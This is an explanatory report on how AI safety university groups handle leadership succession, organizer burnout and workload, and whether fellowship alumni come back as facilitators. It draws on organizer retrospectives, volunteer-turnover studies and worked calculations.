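A group needs someone to recruit facilitators, train them, assign them to cohorts and notice when one is struggling, whether the facilitators are recent alumni or researchers. If that person graduates without a replacement, the next round of the fellowship can go badly even if plenty of people are willing to teach. Some organizers therefore think a leader should start looking for a successor a year or more before leaving, and treat this as part of the job from the start.

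Kintana goes further and calls planning the handover a club leader's first priority. If nobody takes over, the group's work stops, and restarting a group is much harder than keeping one going. He also thinks sudden changes of role cause resentment, because senior members feel that the new people aren't doing their jobs and the new people feel set up to fail.

Groups can also decline without closing. *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* uses "fizzling out" both for groups that disband and for groups that continue in poor shape, where members may learn little, or events may draw nobody or not happen at all. The post's author thinks most organizers already agree that succession matters but plan for it too late or never get round to it.

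### What organizers say goes wrong

The most detailed advice comes from effective altruism groups. Antonio spent two months studying leadership transitions as a contractor for the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports these groups. Antonio drew on several interviews with organizers, the team's own views, and feedback from mentors in its support programme. Antonio has "moderate confidence" in the findings, describes the evidence as anecdotal, and is less sure about how to hand over a role than about how to find a successor. AI safety groups may also differ, since one difficulty Antonio lists is that good candidates leave effective altruism groups to start or join AI safety groups.

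Antonio describes four ways in which transitions fail. Some leaders don't see the problem coming, because they assume a keen member will take over or haven't talked to enough members to know who might. Others know that succession can be slow but think their group is an exception, so they count on one person without asking why that person would want the job. Some choose a good successor but hand over too quickly, and the new leader can't open the group's files or doesn't know whom to contact at the university. Others follow general advice that doesn't suit their campus.

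Antonio's rule of thumb is to start planning 12 to 18 months before leaving completely. The leader then passes on one piece of work at a time, such as the fellowship's admin or the weekly meeting, and by the last term only advises. Antonio also wants the leader and successor to spend a lot of time working together. He thinks this may be what keeps a successor motivated, though organizers often neglect it and concentrate on logistics.

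Yale's effective altruism group has a similar custom, in which the main organizer spends their final year only advising. According to *Student groups should prioritize succession planning*, this has helped the group take on more work, though the post gives no figures. The custom requires someone ready to lead by their third year, and many young AI safety groups have no such person.

Student unions usually suggest much less than a year. Durham SU's *How To Successfully Handover to Your New Exec Team* recommends two to four weeks, during which the old and new committees both attend every meeting. That period begins after the group has found its new committee. For the search, the University of Toronto's *Transition & Succession* (2013), a handbook chapter for student leaders, advises watching for promising people from the first day instead of waiting for the last two months of the year.

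AI safety organizers recognize the problem too, but have published less about it. The 2024 survey of organizers from 13 AI safety groups began with an online meeting of 13 current and prospective organizers from nine universities. The survey team then asked 11 groups for a written retrospective and received seven. At a workshop that August, about 15 organizers voted on 21 claims and discussed eight of them. The resulting guide describes succession planning as a significant challenge, a view it labels "confident". But succession wasn't one of the 21 claims, and the guide doesn't elaborate, so the survey doesn't show how many groups struggle with it or why.

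### Finding someone who wants the job

Kintana asks whether a candidate cares and whether they can do the work. He thinks caring is about 90% of what matters in a student group, and that ability matters more in senior roles. *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* is more cautious about enthusiasm, because groups tend to hand control to whoever is most excited, and that person may be a poor manager.

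Facilitators can help with the first question. Kintana thinks spending eight weeks with someone is a good way to judge their character, and he wants facilitators to tell the leaders which fellows to talk to. For the second question, he recommends copying Georgia Tech's two-week work trial for every role.

A good volunteer may not want to lead. In *10 mistakes I made during our uni group succession*, Türker, who founded a vegan student club, describes building a team of about ten motivated volunteers, with good planning systems, and expecting them to run the club together. None of them turned out to be a suitable leader, and Türker concluded that a team without a leader becomes disorganized because nobody starts things or delegates.

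Türker then settled on one responsible volunteer and stopped looking for anyone else, but never told her about the plan for fear of scaring her off. She was anxious about her schoolwork and didn't want to be visible. Türker kept trying to encourage her until she left the club. The successor was a friend of a friend who hadn't been involved in the club before.

An AI safety group could easily make the same mistake with a facilitator who loves teaching and hates sending reminders. To avoid this, Türker suggests telling people what they have done well and asking, without pressure, how they would feel about leading one day. Probably the best practical reason to start early is that if a candidate says no in the spring, the group still has time to ask someone else.

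### What belongs in a transition document

Most advice on transition documents includes the same basic items. *Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, which grew out of a workshop in Berkeley, recommends recording each role's duties, account passwords, the group's assets, and past successes and failures. Cardiff Students' Union's *Committee Handover* adds contacts for venues and sponsors, and notes on how each event was organized. Yixiong and Parv recommend how-to guides for recurring tasks, a directory of contacts, and public retrospectives to pass on some of the tacit knowledge. Yale's group keeps its checklists as templates in Asana, a task management program, so a new organizer can open the retreat template and work through it.

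The handover document needs a separate page on money. Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* explains that groups without their own legal entity get their funding through a card with a spending cap. A successor has to know who holds the card, what it may pay for and how much of the budget is left.

Handover notes are easier to write during the year than in the last week of term. In its handover template, UQMS, a student society, tells people to open the document when they start a role, add to it throughout their time in the role and finish it at the end. UQMS also suggests including example emails, which would save a new facilitation lead from working out how to invite a doctoral student to teach.

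These general templates say little about teaching. For an introductory fellowship, the facilitation lead could also record:

- **Session plans:** the plan for each week, how long each part really took, and which questions got people talking.
- **Confusions:** what fellows misunderstood, and any explanation or example that helped. Inner and outer alignment would be an obvious first entry.
- **Readings:** what each text was meant to teach, which ones failed and what replaced them.
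- **Attendance:** how many people came each week, and what those who left gave as their reason.
- **Facilitators:** who might return, who could cover a session, and which topics each person can teach.

The reasons for a choice are easy to leave out of a handover. UBC's group used an online textbook called the AI Safety Atlas partly because its chapters are fairly even in difficulty. Lucy and Josh worried that a syllabus from mixed sources could put a simple blog post next to a technical paper, and leave the same student bored by one and lost in the other. A couple of their students, though, wanted more variety so they could hear different views. A successor who inherited only the reading list wouldn't know about Lucy and Josh's concern or the students' feedback.

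AI readings go out of date quickly, and facilitators can also replace a reading more easily if they know what it was for. UBC's policy group opened in autumn 2024 with the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill. The veto was good discussion material that term, but a later facilitator might want a newer example of how such bills fail.

The handover should also cover changes that a group is still testing. According to *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, many fellows weren't doing the required readings, so the organizers are considering longer sessions that include reading time. They are also adding a trip to a coffee shop between the second and third sessions. If nobody records whether attendance improved, the next lead may have to repeat the experiments.

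*Advice for AI safety university group organizers* lists some warning signs of poor planning: important information stays with individual leaders, current activities always take priority over documentation, and interested students can't find out how to apply for a leadership role. The post also recommends giving successors more responsibility gradually, so they can learn what is hard to write down.

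### The British Columbia handover in 2025

Lucy and Josh could not have followed Antonio's 12-to-18-month rule, because it would have required them to look for successors before UBC's group existed. They decided to start the group after a workshop in May 2024, about a year before they graduated.

They built a team quickly. Four people ran the launch event, which drew more than 50 students. Three of those students offered to volunteer, and two had become core team members by the end of the year. By then the leadership team had 12 people. Lucy's absence in the second term had also given the others useful practice at working without her.

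Both founders had known all along that they were graduating, but they still found it hard to find successors. They now advise other groups to start early and to talk one to one with their most engaged members about whether they are interested and would suit the role. They also want every member of the team, not only the leaders, to write thorough documentation before the school year ends. They regret not holding an end-of-year social for the leadership team, which would have celebrated the handover and made it clear to everyone that new people were in charge.

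Another slip shows why even a small group needs checklists. In the autumn, Josh asked fellows after the first and last sessions whether they intended to work on AI risk. He forgot the survey in the spring, so the new leaders can't compare the two terms.

The successors kept the group's basic purpose but planned several changes. The founders had recorded what failed, including that hardly anyone did the optional projects, so the successors planned to build a project into each technical and governance programme, with ready-made ideas and clear criteria for success. They also wanted to list the skills that competitive research programmes require, and to hold monthly dinners with people in Vancouver who work on AI safety.

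At least one programme continued after the handover. The event page for UBC AI Safety's *Fall 2025 AI Policy Reading Group Session 1* (2025) shows 18 sign-ups and a waitlist, though sign-ups for a first meeting usually exceed later attendance. One host, Sana Shams, had commented on a draft of the founders' retrospective, so the new team probably had some direct contact with the old one.

### A calendar for a facilitation lead

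Suppose a student manages a fellowship's facilitators and graduates in May of her fourth year. Eighteen months earlier is November of her third year, just as the autumn fellowship ends. The calendar below combines Antonio's timing with a trial, a term of shared work and a change of lead in January.

| Month | Outgoing lead | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| November, 18 months before leaving | Asks each facilitator which fellows might lead well, and starts the transition document | Finishes the fellowship |
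| December | Talks to the three or four people named, and describes the job honestly | Decides whether it appeals |
| January | Trains new facilitators, including at least two candidates | Joins the training |
| February | Watches each candidate lead a session and gives feedback | Leads a cohort |
| March | Asks the candidates to take turns running the facilitators' meeting | Runs some of the meetings |
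| April | Sets each candidate a two-week task, such as planning the autumn timetable | Does the task |
| May, 12 months before leaving | Chooses a successor and asks another candidate to be the backup | Accepts, and agrees the dates |
| June to August | Revises the syllabus with the successor | Tries to follow the transition document and marks the gaps |
| September | Runs recruitment and applications | Sorts fellows into cohorts and assigns facilitators |
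| October | Sits in on facilitators' meetings | Runs the meetings and handles complaints |
| November | Reviews the term with the successor | Starts looking for the next successor |
| December | Hands over the accounts and tells everyone who is in charge | Recruits spring facilitators |
| January | Becomes an adviser, with a short weekly call | Takes over |
| February to April | Answers questions, but doesn't run anything | Runs the spring round |
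| May | Graduates, after a party for the team | Books a call with her for September |

January is a good time to switch because the successor has just been through the busy autumn round with help, and the spring round is usually smaller. *Tips for Leadership Transitions*, from Dwight Hall, Yale's centre for student public service, also recommends changing leaders at the start of the calendar year, so that outgoing leaders are still around to mentor their successors. The call in September matters because the successor will then run autumn recruitment alone for the first time.

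The calendar limits who can take the job. A fellow who is in the third year of a four-year degree that first November will graduate at the same time as the lead, and so will someone in the first year of a two-year master's. A second-year could run the programme for two terms and then advise for one, while a first-year could run it for four. A group that recruits mostly master's students would have to shorten the calendar or find a younger student. *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* gives similar advice to groups whose leaders are all in the same year.

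With a second-year successor, the next search has to begin two months before she takes over. This is manageable because the first steps are only asking facilitators for names and having a few conversations. *Volunteer Leadership Succession*, from California State University, Northridge, likewise tells leaders to start looking for a successor as soon as they take office.

A lead who starts planning the handover in January of her final year can still ask someone directly to take over, run the spring round with them and write the handover document as they go. But she would lose the trial and, more importantly, the chance to replace a candidate who changes their mind.

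### Structure, control and the missing successor

Organizers who start planning early can plan too much. Antonio agrees that a group needs a reasonably clear division of roles, but says organizers often spend a lot of time designing committees, which leaves less time for meeting members and working with a successor. UBC had one lead for each programme, and a group with four cohorts probably doesn't need a more complex structure.

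CSUN suggests that larger groups appoint a "president-elect" or a vice president who always moves up. Everyone then knows who will lead next, but the group commits to someone before that person has done the job. Türker's experience shows how hard it can be to let go of the wrong candidate, though the backup in the calendar makes this easier.

A long overlap also gives the outgoing leader more time to interfere. Even after finding a successor, Türker kept calling meetings, drafting plans, delegating tasks and stepping in whenever something went wrong. The volunteers still saw Türker as the leader and rarely challenged Türker's proposals. They began to offer their own ideas only when Türker stopped talking. Türker eventually left and the club survived, but the transition took longer and caused more stress than necessary. Türker's later handover of an effective altruism group went much more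 smoothly.

Successors need to be able to change the plan. Antonio warns that they lose motivation if nobody listens to their ideas, and a student who led Oxford's AI safety group regretted continuing the previous year's plan with little scrutiny. A transition document can help by separating facts, such as the deadline for booking rooms, from preferences the next lead can reconsider, such as running an eight-week course.

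Antonio accepts that some groups have no natural successor, and even a leader who starts 18 months ahead can't make someone want the job. YUSU's *Committee Handovers*, from the student union at York in England, tells committees in this position to write a handover anyway, because other students may restart the activity later.

Restarting a group is a lot to ask of a student, though. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Chin and Rodskog lead with funding from Kairos, identifies two main burdens for founders. They have to speak in public and become the campus's "AI safety person", usually alone, and the work takes a lot of time. The initiative now looks for potential founders and is considering sending experienced organizers to do some of the early work. This could make a lapsed group easier to revive, but an existing group can get help sooner. Through Pathfinder, Kairos matches new leaders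 with experienced organizers for regular calls and gives them access to dozens of articles on running a group, so a willing but inexperienced successor doesn't have to depend entirely on the previous leader.

Organizers who expect AI to automate most research within a few years may doubt that an 18-month plan is worth their time. *Advice for AI safety university group organizers* takes such forecasts seriously and tells people who do impactful research not to give it up for more organizing. It still recommends planning for succession, because capable new students arrive every year and the forecasts could be wrong. Most of the early steps also help straight away. For example, a candidate who leads a cohort in February is teaching that term's fellows, even if she doesn't later take over the group.

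## Burnout, early departures and the case for running less

Planning a handover adds another job for leaders who may already have too many. Some organizers would instead work out how much time leaders can spare without harming their health, degrees or research, and run only what fits. If that means running two cohorts instead of four, the group shrinks, but its leaders may still be willing to run it next term and have time to prepare for their own careers.

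### Burnout, overload and fear

The usual definition of burnout comes from the World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019), which describes it as the result of chronic stress at work that a person hasn't managed successfully. It has three parts: exhaustion, growing distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness. WHO doesn't class burnout as a medical condition, and it reserves the word for work, which would seem to exclude a student running a club. But researchers often apply it to volunteers, and *When work interferes with life* traces the term to American research in the 1970s on exhausted volunteer workers.

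Students use the word "burnout" more loosely. At UBC's launch event, Lucy and Josh had people place themselves on a line by how much they agreed with statements such as "I feel burnt out trying to keep up with AI news". Someone could agree with that and still enjoy leading a cohort every week.

Overload, or having too much to do, is easy to confuse with burnout. *Burnout subtypes in the German working population* sorted about 600 workers into four profiles, two of them heavily overloaded. The "worn-out" workers were exhausted and cynical. The "frenetic" workers had nearly as much to do and were more tired than people without burnout, but they scored only 1.3 for cynicism, against 4.1 for the worn-out, and rated their own effectiveness higher than any other group did. *Burnout and workplace dehumanization at the supermarket*, a study of Italian staff during the COVID-19 outbreak, also separated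 a "burnout" profile from an "overextended" one, and found no significant difference in how overloaded the two groups felt. A leader's hours alone therefore won't show whether the leader is burning out.

Fear of AI is a different problem from burnout, which tends to make people pull away from the field. Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, told Forbes she left because "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI." She responded by taking on more work in the field, and Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* reports that she now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety.

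Fear can still lead to burnout. *Advice for AI safety university group organizers* calls a strong sense of urgency combined with powerlessness "a recipe for burnout", especially for students who feel nobody around them understands. It suggests emotional support could become a group's most important function, and recommends social events unrelated to AI, personal check-ins during meetings, and leaders who visibly take breaks. Cancelling a cohort frees an evening for an overloaded leader, but it won't reduce fear, and cutting socials to save time could make things worse.

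### Studies of volunteers and students

Nobody seems to have measured burnout among AI safety organizers, so the closest evidence comes from other volunteers and from students in general.

*A New Look at Job Demands, Resources, and Volunteers' Intentions to Leave* (Magrone, Montani and colleagues, 2024) surveyed volunteers at Italian cultural, first-aid and other associations in early 2021. About a third were students. The 220 people in the main analysis reported how much volunteering interfered with their private lives, how exhausted and cynical it made them, and whether they wanted to quit. People who reported more interference were both more exhausted and more cynical, but only cynicism helped explain the link between interference and wanting to quit, accounting for about a third of it.

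Among volunteers who got little practical help or training from the association, those with more interference were clearly more cynical (a slope of 0.57). Among those who got plenty, the slope was 0.17, too small to distinguish from zero. The pattern was similar for appreciation. The survey took place at a single point during the pandemic, so it can't establish cause, and the most burned-out volunteers may have already left. The results still suggest watching for growing cynicism as well as tiredness. An exhausted facilitator who still likes the fellowship may just need a week off, while one who has started to find it pointless is probably closer to leaving.

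Holtrop, Soo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Volunteer Turnover Reasons, Intentions, and Behavior*, asked adult Scout volunteers in Australia, who gave about seven hours a week, why they had ever considered leaving. Of the 2,235 who gave usable answers, 48% mentioned personal commitments such as work and family, and 32% mentioned high demands or a lack of resources. A year later, the researchers checked the membership register to see who had quit. Those who had complained of high demands were no more likely to have quit than the others, at about 11% in both groups. Those who had mentioned personal commitments were somewhat more likely to have quit than those who had not, at 13% against 9%.

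However, one in nine of these Scout volunteers wanted to leave but felt they had to stay. About half of them had complained of high demands or a lack of resources, compared with 29% of those who were happy to stay. A student group that looks only at its return rate would count such reluctant volunteers as successes. Students may feel less bound to stay than the Scout volunteers, most of whom were middle-aged and over half of whom had children in the organization.

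Across the wider research, burnout and quitting do seem to go together. Forner, Holtrop and colleagues combined 117 studies of 55,335 volunteers in *Predictors of turnover amongst volunteers*. Their summary for volunteer organizations, *The great (volunteer) resignation* (2022), lists burnout among the strongest predictors of leaving that an organization can act on, along with support, autonomy and a feeling of contributing something useful. But Holtrop and colleagues point out that only three of the studies recorded who actually left. The rest relied on substitutes such as people's stated intentions, which the Scout study suggests are an imperfect guide.

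Two smaller studies give reasons to doubt that cutting hours is enough. Allen and Meuller, in *The revolving door*, surveyed volunteers at an animal welfare organization and found tentative evidence that unclear roles and having little say contribute to burnout, which in turn contributes to wanting to quit. In *Student Burnout as a Function of Personality, Social Support, and Workload* (2003), a study of 149 college students, those who felt they had a heavy workload were more burned out, but the actual amount of academic and paid work had little to do with it. Students who took part in extracurricular activities tended to be less burned out, though this may be partly because burned-out students drop their clubs.

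On this evidence, halving the number of cohorts may do little for a leader who gets no help, can't tell which tasks are theirs and is never thanked. Running less probably works best when the group also uses the time saved to support the people who remain.

### A reluctant leader at Oxford

The student who led Oxford's AI safety group for a year has described in detail how a leader can end up with too much to do. The student wrote the account from memory and hadn't shown it to the other organizers, who might disagree.

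The group's trouble began when it recruited technical students interested in safety research. When it needed a new leader, it had many clever members who thought research was more interesting and prestigious than organizing. The student who took over was already busy and stressed, didn't feel suited to the job, and accepted it mainly because nobody else seemed willing.

The new leader largely kept the previous year's plan, which included weekly talks, socials with free food, reading groups, and research projects that took students about five hours a week for eight weeks. The leader also wanted the group to appeal to philosophers, economists and engineers, and badly underestimated how long everything would take. As a result, the team did many things passably but few well.

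Delegation helped with only some of the work. Other students were happy to take charge of projects they liked, and the leader credits them with the group's biggest successes. But the leader felt awkward giving fellow students unpleasant jobs, and therefore often handled the posters, rooms and emails personally.

After about a month the leader had lost most of their enthusiasm but carried on out of obligation, with constant low-level stress. The leader found this very hard to talk about, because it felt like a personal failure and they didn't want to let the others down. The rest of the team therefore had less reason to cut the talks or take over the emails, and the leader kept feeling behind.

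The leader was clearly overloaded, and their loss of enthusiasm resembles the second part of WHO's definition of burnout, though the author doesn't call this burnout. But the leader kept the group going and handed it over successfully, which the author puts down to luck. The leader was much like the Scout volunteers who wanted to leave but felt they had to stay.

An organizer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison came closer to collapse. In *Things EA Group Organisers Need To Hear*, the blogger layabolitionist describes becoming in effect co-president of the university's effective altruism group and president of a new animal advocacy group while taking five classes. One of the other key leaders graduated and several took time away for their mental health, leaving the author with many new duties and little guidance. Attendance fell until the author sometimes sat alone in the office hoping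 someone would drop by. The author took every failure personally, having heard that this was some of the most valuable work in the world.

By the middle of the spring semester, the author was depressed and sometimes short-tempered with colleagues. The author made one colleague president of the animal advocacy group, gave the newsletter to someone already training for it, and resigned from everything. Both groups finished the semester more or less unharmed, and the author's only regret about stepping back is not doing it sooner.

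layabolitionist also describes a friend with duties in both the effective altruism and AI safety groups and six classes, who eventually had to take time off from university. When someone leaves a small team in the middle of a term, the others either absorb the work or drop it. If they absorb it, they may be the next to leave.

### Ways to run less

The former leader of Oxford's group now recommends choosing activities the team is good at and enjoys, and saying openly which activities the group won't run. The leader liked hosting reading groups, co-working sessions and research sprints, but found talks and logistics stressful. In hindsight, the leader thinks two or three talks at the start of the year, followed by more socials, would have been enough, because many of the keenest members were excited about socials even without a talk.

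The former leader suggests keeping a shared list of every recurring chore so that the team can divide them fairly. Each person could also take charge of a whole area they care about, with little central management. A group needs both, because chores that nobody enjoys, such as booking rooms, still have to be done.

The former leader also regrets never deciding in advance when to drop an activity. A group could agree in September, for example, to end a talk series if fewer than 15 people come to two talks in a row. It would then have a reason to stop that doesn't depend on a leader admitting to being tired. The former leader thinks organizers should be open about how much energy they have and plan around it, as they would a budget. To start, everyone on the team could say each month how many hours they can really give.

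Lucy and Josh had a similar problem at UBC. They tried to do too much too quickly after their successful launch event, and even with strict prioritizing, their programmes took more time and energy than they had expected. They saved some time by limiting leadership meetings to people who needed to be there.

A programme built around the leaders' tastes may neglect newcomers. The Oxford leader disliked hosting very general introductory events, but beginners often find a group through them. As a partial solution, the account recommends that groups recruit, from the start, people who enjoy organizing. They could take over the introductory events and might later want to lead. This won't help an overstretched leader this term, but it addresses the cause of Oxford's problem more directly than cancelling talks does.

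### How many hours a cohort takes

Leaders need realistic estimates of how long each activity takes before they can decide how much to run. The organizer of the Christchurch fellowship spent about 150 hours making and running its eight-week course, or nearly 19 hours for each week of teaching. The total includes adapting BlueDot Impact's materials into slides, so a second round should take less time. The organizer had also found a co-facilitator for that round. They had no regrets and called the course the highest-impact thing they had done all year.

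Leading a cohort on an established course takes much less work. AI Safety, Ethics and Society requires roughly five hours a week from facilitators for 12 weeks, about 60 hours in total, plus an hour of training. Each week in the main part of the course includes a 90-minute session and around three hours of reading, attendance reports and follow-up. In the last four weeks, facilitators run one- to two-hour sessions where participants get feedback on their projects. Facilitators receive example session plans and check in with staff weekly, and someone else handles admissions. The course pays $500 for each extra group, a third of the rate for the first, presumably because the facilitator has already done most of the preparation.

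Suppose a campus group has four students who can each spare five hours a week, and teaching each cohort takes one student all five hours. The time left for teaching depends on how long admin takes. Oxford's former leader advises people with the same habits to double or triple their time estimates, especially for organizing and admin. The table shows what happens if the group expects five hours of admin a week but it takes two or three times as long.

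| Admin per week | Hours left for teaching | Cohorts | Places, at ten per cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours, as planned | 15 | 3 | 30 |
| 10 hours | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 15 hours | 5 | 1 | 10 |

If the group opens three cohorts and the admin takes 15 hours, the four students have to find another ten hours a week between them. That time will probably come from sleep, coursework or research.

The drawback of opening only one cohort is that the group would have at most ten new alumni from whom to find its next facilitators and leader, and 20 applicants would miss out. It is unclear how much those applicants would lose. UBC's fellows were not much more likely to say they intended to work on AI risk after the course than before it, although only 22 people answered the first survey and 16 the last. But Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and guess that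 the group influenced some of them.

### Guarding time for research

The other reason to run less is that leaders may have something better to do. *Advice for AI safety university group organizers* made this argument in early 2025, after forecasts of rapid AI progress had become more common. It cites the prominent AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whose median estimate in November 2023 was that AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs in 13 years. By January 2025 she thought progress on tasks that take experts several hours was almost twice as fast as she had expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, gave about even odds that AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs by the end of 2027.

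The post argues that once AI can do nearly all remote work, it will also do most alignment research and make human safety researchers largely obsolete, so there is a deadline for training new ones. It adds that the most impactful careers from AI safety groups have often been those of the organizers. An organizer who gives up research time to run another cohort may therefore be sacrificing the group's best result.

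The advice depends on whether the organizer already does impactful research. Those who do should protect their research time and favour activities that also help their research, such as a reading group on papers they wanted to read anyway. Those who don't should ask whether they could become impactful researchers within two or three years. If so, they can use the group to get there, for example by running a study group on a subject they need to learn. Lucy and Josh give similar advice and also suggest co-working sessions where members work on their own projects or applications.

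The same post also argues for keeping groups alive, but small and with a low workload. Its reasons are that new students arrive each year, the forecasts could be wrong, and a group could be useful for advocacy later and may help students cope with their fears. Leaders can limit how much they give up by choosing activities that don't compete much with their other priorities.

One weakness of the argument is that it treats research as the main thing organizers could contribute. In 2026, Kairos argued that the field's largest gap was no longer researchers but generalists, people who can run programmes and start new projects. Running a fellowship is good practice for a student who might become a generalist. It may not feel that way at the time, and layabolitionist thought organizing had done little for their own career except show commitment to effective altruism.

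The post also recommends prioritizing graduate students, since they could contribute sooner. A commenter replied that people with little experience in AI safety have often produced some of the best work, and that over two years undergraduates will often look more promising. If the commenter is right, a fellowship for undergraduates can be worthwhile even on short timelines.

### Students who leave within a year

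More recent evidence suggests that some students do contribute very quickly. When Kairos started in 2024, it estimated that the most talented people it supported would take one to three years to have an impact. It worried that this might be too slow and considered redirecting much of its work. In 2026, Kairos put the figure at about five to nine months for the most promising people in its programmes. It thinks this is mainly because people now feel more urgency about moving into direct work. Some have dropped out of university to do it, and others have left well-paid jobs in other industries.

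The estimate describes a select group, which Kairos says is hard to define precisely but might mean the top 10% of participants in SPAR, its research training programme, and the top 30% in Pathfinder, its programme for organizers. The estimate appeared in an announcement of new funding and job openings, without the data behind it. Most fellows in a campus cohort will take longer, and many will never work in the field.

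Even so, the new figure weakens the argument that AI timelines are too short to justify teaching beginners. If a promising student needs three years, one who starts a fellowship in autumn 2026 might not contribute to research until late 2029, when AI may be doing most of it. A student who needs only nine months would contribute by the following summer. Kairos drew this conclusion and is expanding its support for university groups.

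But the group may lose that student just as quickly. Someone who starts a fellowship in late September and moves into full-time work five to nine months later leaves between late February and late June. They might facilitate in the spring, or leave before the spring cohort finishes. Organizers who leave that fast would also be gone before they could complete a year-long handover.

Early departures also make it harder to recruit facilitators. Suppose a group has four cohorts that each end with five fellows. If all four facilitators and the five keenest fellows leave for jobs or research programmes, the group needs four of the remaining 15 fellows to volunteer, which is more than one in four. It has also lost the people who probably knew the material best.

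Asking these students to stay for the group's sake would be hard to justify, because the group exists partly to help people start such careers. The group could instead ask a student who expects to leave in March to lead only the first three weeks of a spring cohort, with a co-facilitator who then takes over. It would need to ask in November and open only as many cohorts as the co-facilitators could finish on their own.

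## Whether enough past participants come forward, and whether facilitating keeps them

Training alumni as facilitators keeps a programme going only if enough of them volunteer and then stay for a while. Few groups have published figures for either, but partial figures from Georgia Tech and the University of British Columbia (UBC) suggest that a group can easily fall short.

### Georgia Tech's 90% and 20%

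Yixiong and Parv estimate that more than 90% of Georgia Tech's organizers and engaged members in 2024–25 were past fellows. They also estimate that fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members.

Both can be true at once. The group ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students that year, or about 112 fellows at seven per cohort. If 20 of them (18%) became engaged, and two other people got involved without taking the fellowship, past fellows would make up 20 of the group's 22 engaged people, or 91%. The organizers call the fellowship "high recall and low precision", meaning that nearly everyone who becomes active has taken it, but so have many people who don't.

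A group planning next term's cohorts needs the 20% figure, because the 90% figure would rise to 100% if only two fellows had stayed and nobody had joined any other way. The 90% figure also doesn't show that the fellowship caused people to become engaged, since students who already care about AI safety will probably sign up for it when they arrive.

The 20% is an upper limit on the share of fellows who might facilitate, because engaged members also include organizers and researchers. A cohort of seven fellows produces at most 1.4 engaged members. If no facilitators returned, at least seven in ten of those members would have to lead a cohort the next term to keep the number of facilitators steady. If half returned, more than a third would have to.

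An executive board is much easier to fill than a roster of facilitators. Georgia Tech's profile of the group lists a ten-member board and more than 70 fellows a semester. Replacing the whole board every year would take ten of the roughly 140 fellows from two semesters, or about 7%, so a group can have a full board and still be short of facilitators.

Conversion also depends on who joins a programme. About half of the people who submitted work to the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative's track at a campus AI hackathon later took the fellowship or became engaged members. These people had already finished a project. By contrast, the self-study cohorts kept only two of about 40 people. The group blames the format, concluding that "a demanding curriculum just cannot be hosted in a low contact way".

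### How many facilitators have to return

Next term's facilitators are the ones who return plus the fellows who convert, which gives a replacement rule:

**Next term's facilitators ÷ this term's = return rate + (conversion rate × fellows per facilitator)**

The supply of facilitators holds steady when the number of new facilitators per current facilitator and the share of current facilitators who return add up to 1. At UBC, Lucy and Josh had four groups in the first term, and one of 32 fellows volunteered to facilitate. Assuming one facilitator per group, each facilitator had eight fellows, so new volunteers contribute 8 × 1/32, or 0.25. The other 0.75 has to come from returning facilitators.

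With five fellows per facilitator and the same conversion rate, a group gains only 0.16 new facilitators for each current one, so 84% of facilitators have to return. A group could reach that ratio by running small cohorts, or by giving ten fellows two facilitators, as MIT's group does. The table shows the return rate a group needs at other conversion rates.

| Conversion rate | Return rate needed, 8 fellows per facilitator | Return rate needed, 5 fellows per facilitator |
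|---|---|---|
| 1 in 32, as at UBC | 75% | 84% |
| 1 in 16 | 50% | 69% |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 50% |
| 1 in 8 | 0% | 38% |
| 1 in 5 | 0%, with facilitators to spare | 0% |

Student facilitators probably can't achieve the rates in the top row, because many have three semesters or fewer left after the fellowship. If a facilitator has a 75% chance of returning after every term, the average stay is four terms, and at 84% it is more than six.

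A more realistic hope is that facilitators serve two terms each, which means a return rate of 50%. With eight fellows per facilitator, one fellow in 16 then has to volunteer to facilitate, twice UBC's rate.

A group that isn't replacing all the facilitators it loses may not notice for a while. With UBC's conversion rate, eight fellows per facilitator and half the facilitators returning, each term has 75% as many facilitators as the last. Eight facilitators become six the next term, then four or five, then about three. A leader who sees only one or two of these drops could easily attribute them to a bad term.

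UBC didn't need to replace all four facilitators straight away, because it ran only two technical introductory groups in the second term. The new volunteer and one returning facilitator would have been enough. The following autumn is harder, because a group that wants four cohorts again has to double its number of facilitators. Even if both spring facilitators return, it needs two more from the spring fellows, or one in eight if each cohort has eight fellows. The sum in the rule should therefore match next term's planned cohorts divided by this term's. For many groups, that ratio will be below 1 in the spring and well above it in the autumn.

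One volunteer out of 32 fellows is also very little data. If each fellow decided independently, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.1% to 16%. With eight fellows per facilitator, the low end would add almost no new facilitators, while the high end would add about 1.3 for each current one, enough for the group to grow even if every current facilitator left.

Even a group that knows its return and volunteering rates can end up short of facilitators by chance. If four facilitators each have a 75% chance of returning and 32 fellows each have a 1-in-32 chance of volunteering, the group will have four facilitators next term on average, but about 36% of the time it will have fewer. A group that needs to avoid canceling a cohort should aim for an expected number of facilitators comfortably above what it needs.

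### Counting the fellows who finish

The conversion rate and the cohort size must be based on the same people. If UBC's four groups had each shrunk from eight fellows to five, the one volunteer would be 1 in 20 of those who finished, and 5 × 1/20 gives 0.25 volunteers per group, the same as 8 × 1/32. Multiplying the five finishers by the original 1 in 32 would understate the supply.

Dropout also varies between courses. In 2025–26, Georgia Tech's technical cohorts kept about 50% of their fellows and its policy cohorts kept about 85%. If those rates held for everyone the group accepted, about 63 technical fellows and 37 policy fellows finished, so the policy course produced more than a third of the finishers from a quarter of the places.

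However, many of those finishers may not be able to lead a cohort on campus. Of the 43 places on the policy course, 27 were online. In the autumn technical course, 28 fellows met in person and 30 online. If half of the in-person fellows finished, the group had 14 obvious candidates to lead the spring's in-person cohorts. It accepted 50 in-person technical fellows that spring, enough for five cohorts of ten. If no facilitators returned, five of the 14 would have had to volunteer, and the group also wanted its best fellows as organizers and researchers. More than half of the in-person fellows may have finished, since the organizers found it easier to keep people engaged face to face.

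AIS Collab Germany, a mostly online course for students and professionals, had similar losses. In winter 2023, 118 people applied, 63 came to at least one session and 30 completed the course. In summer 2024, 60 people came at least once and 38 completed it.

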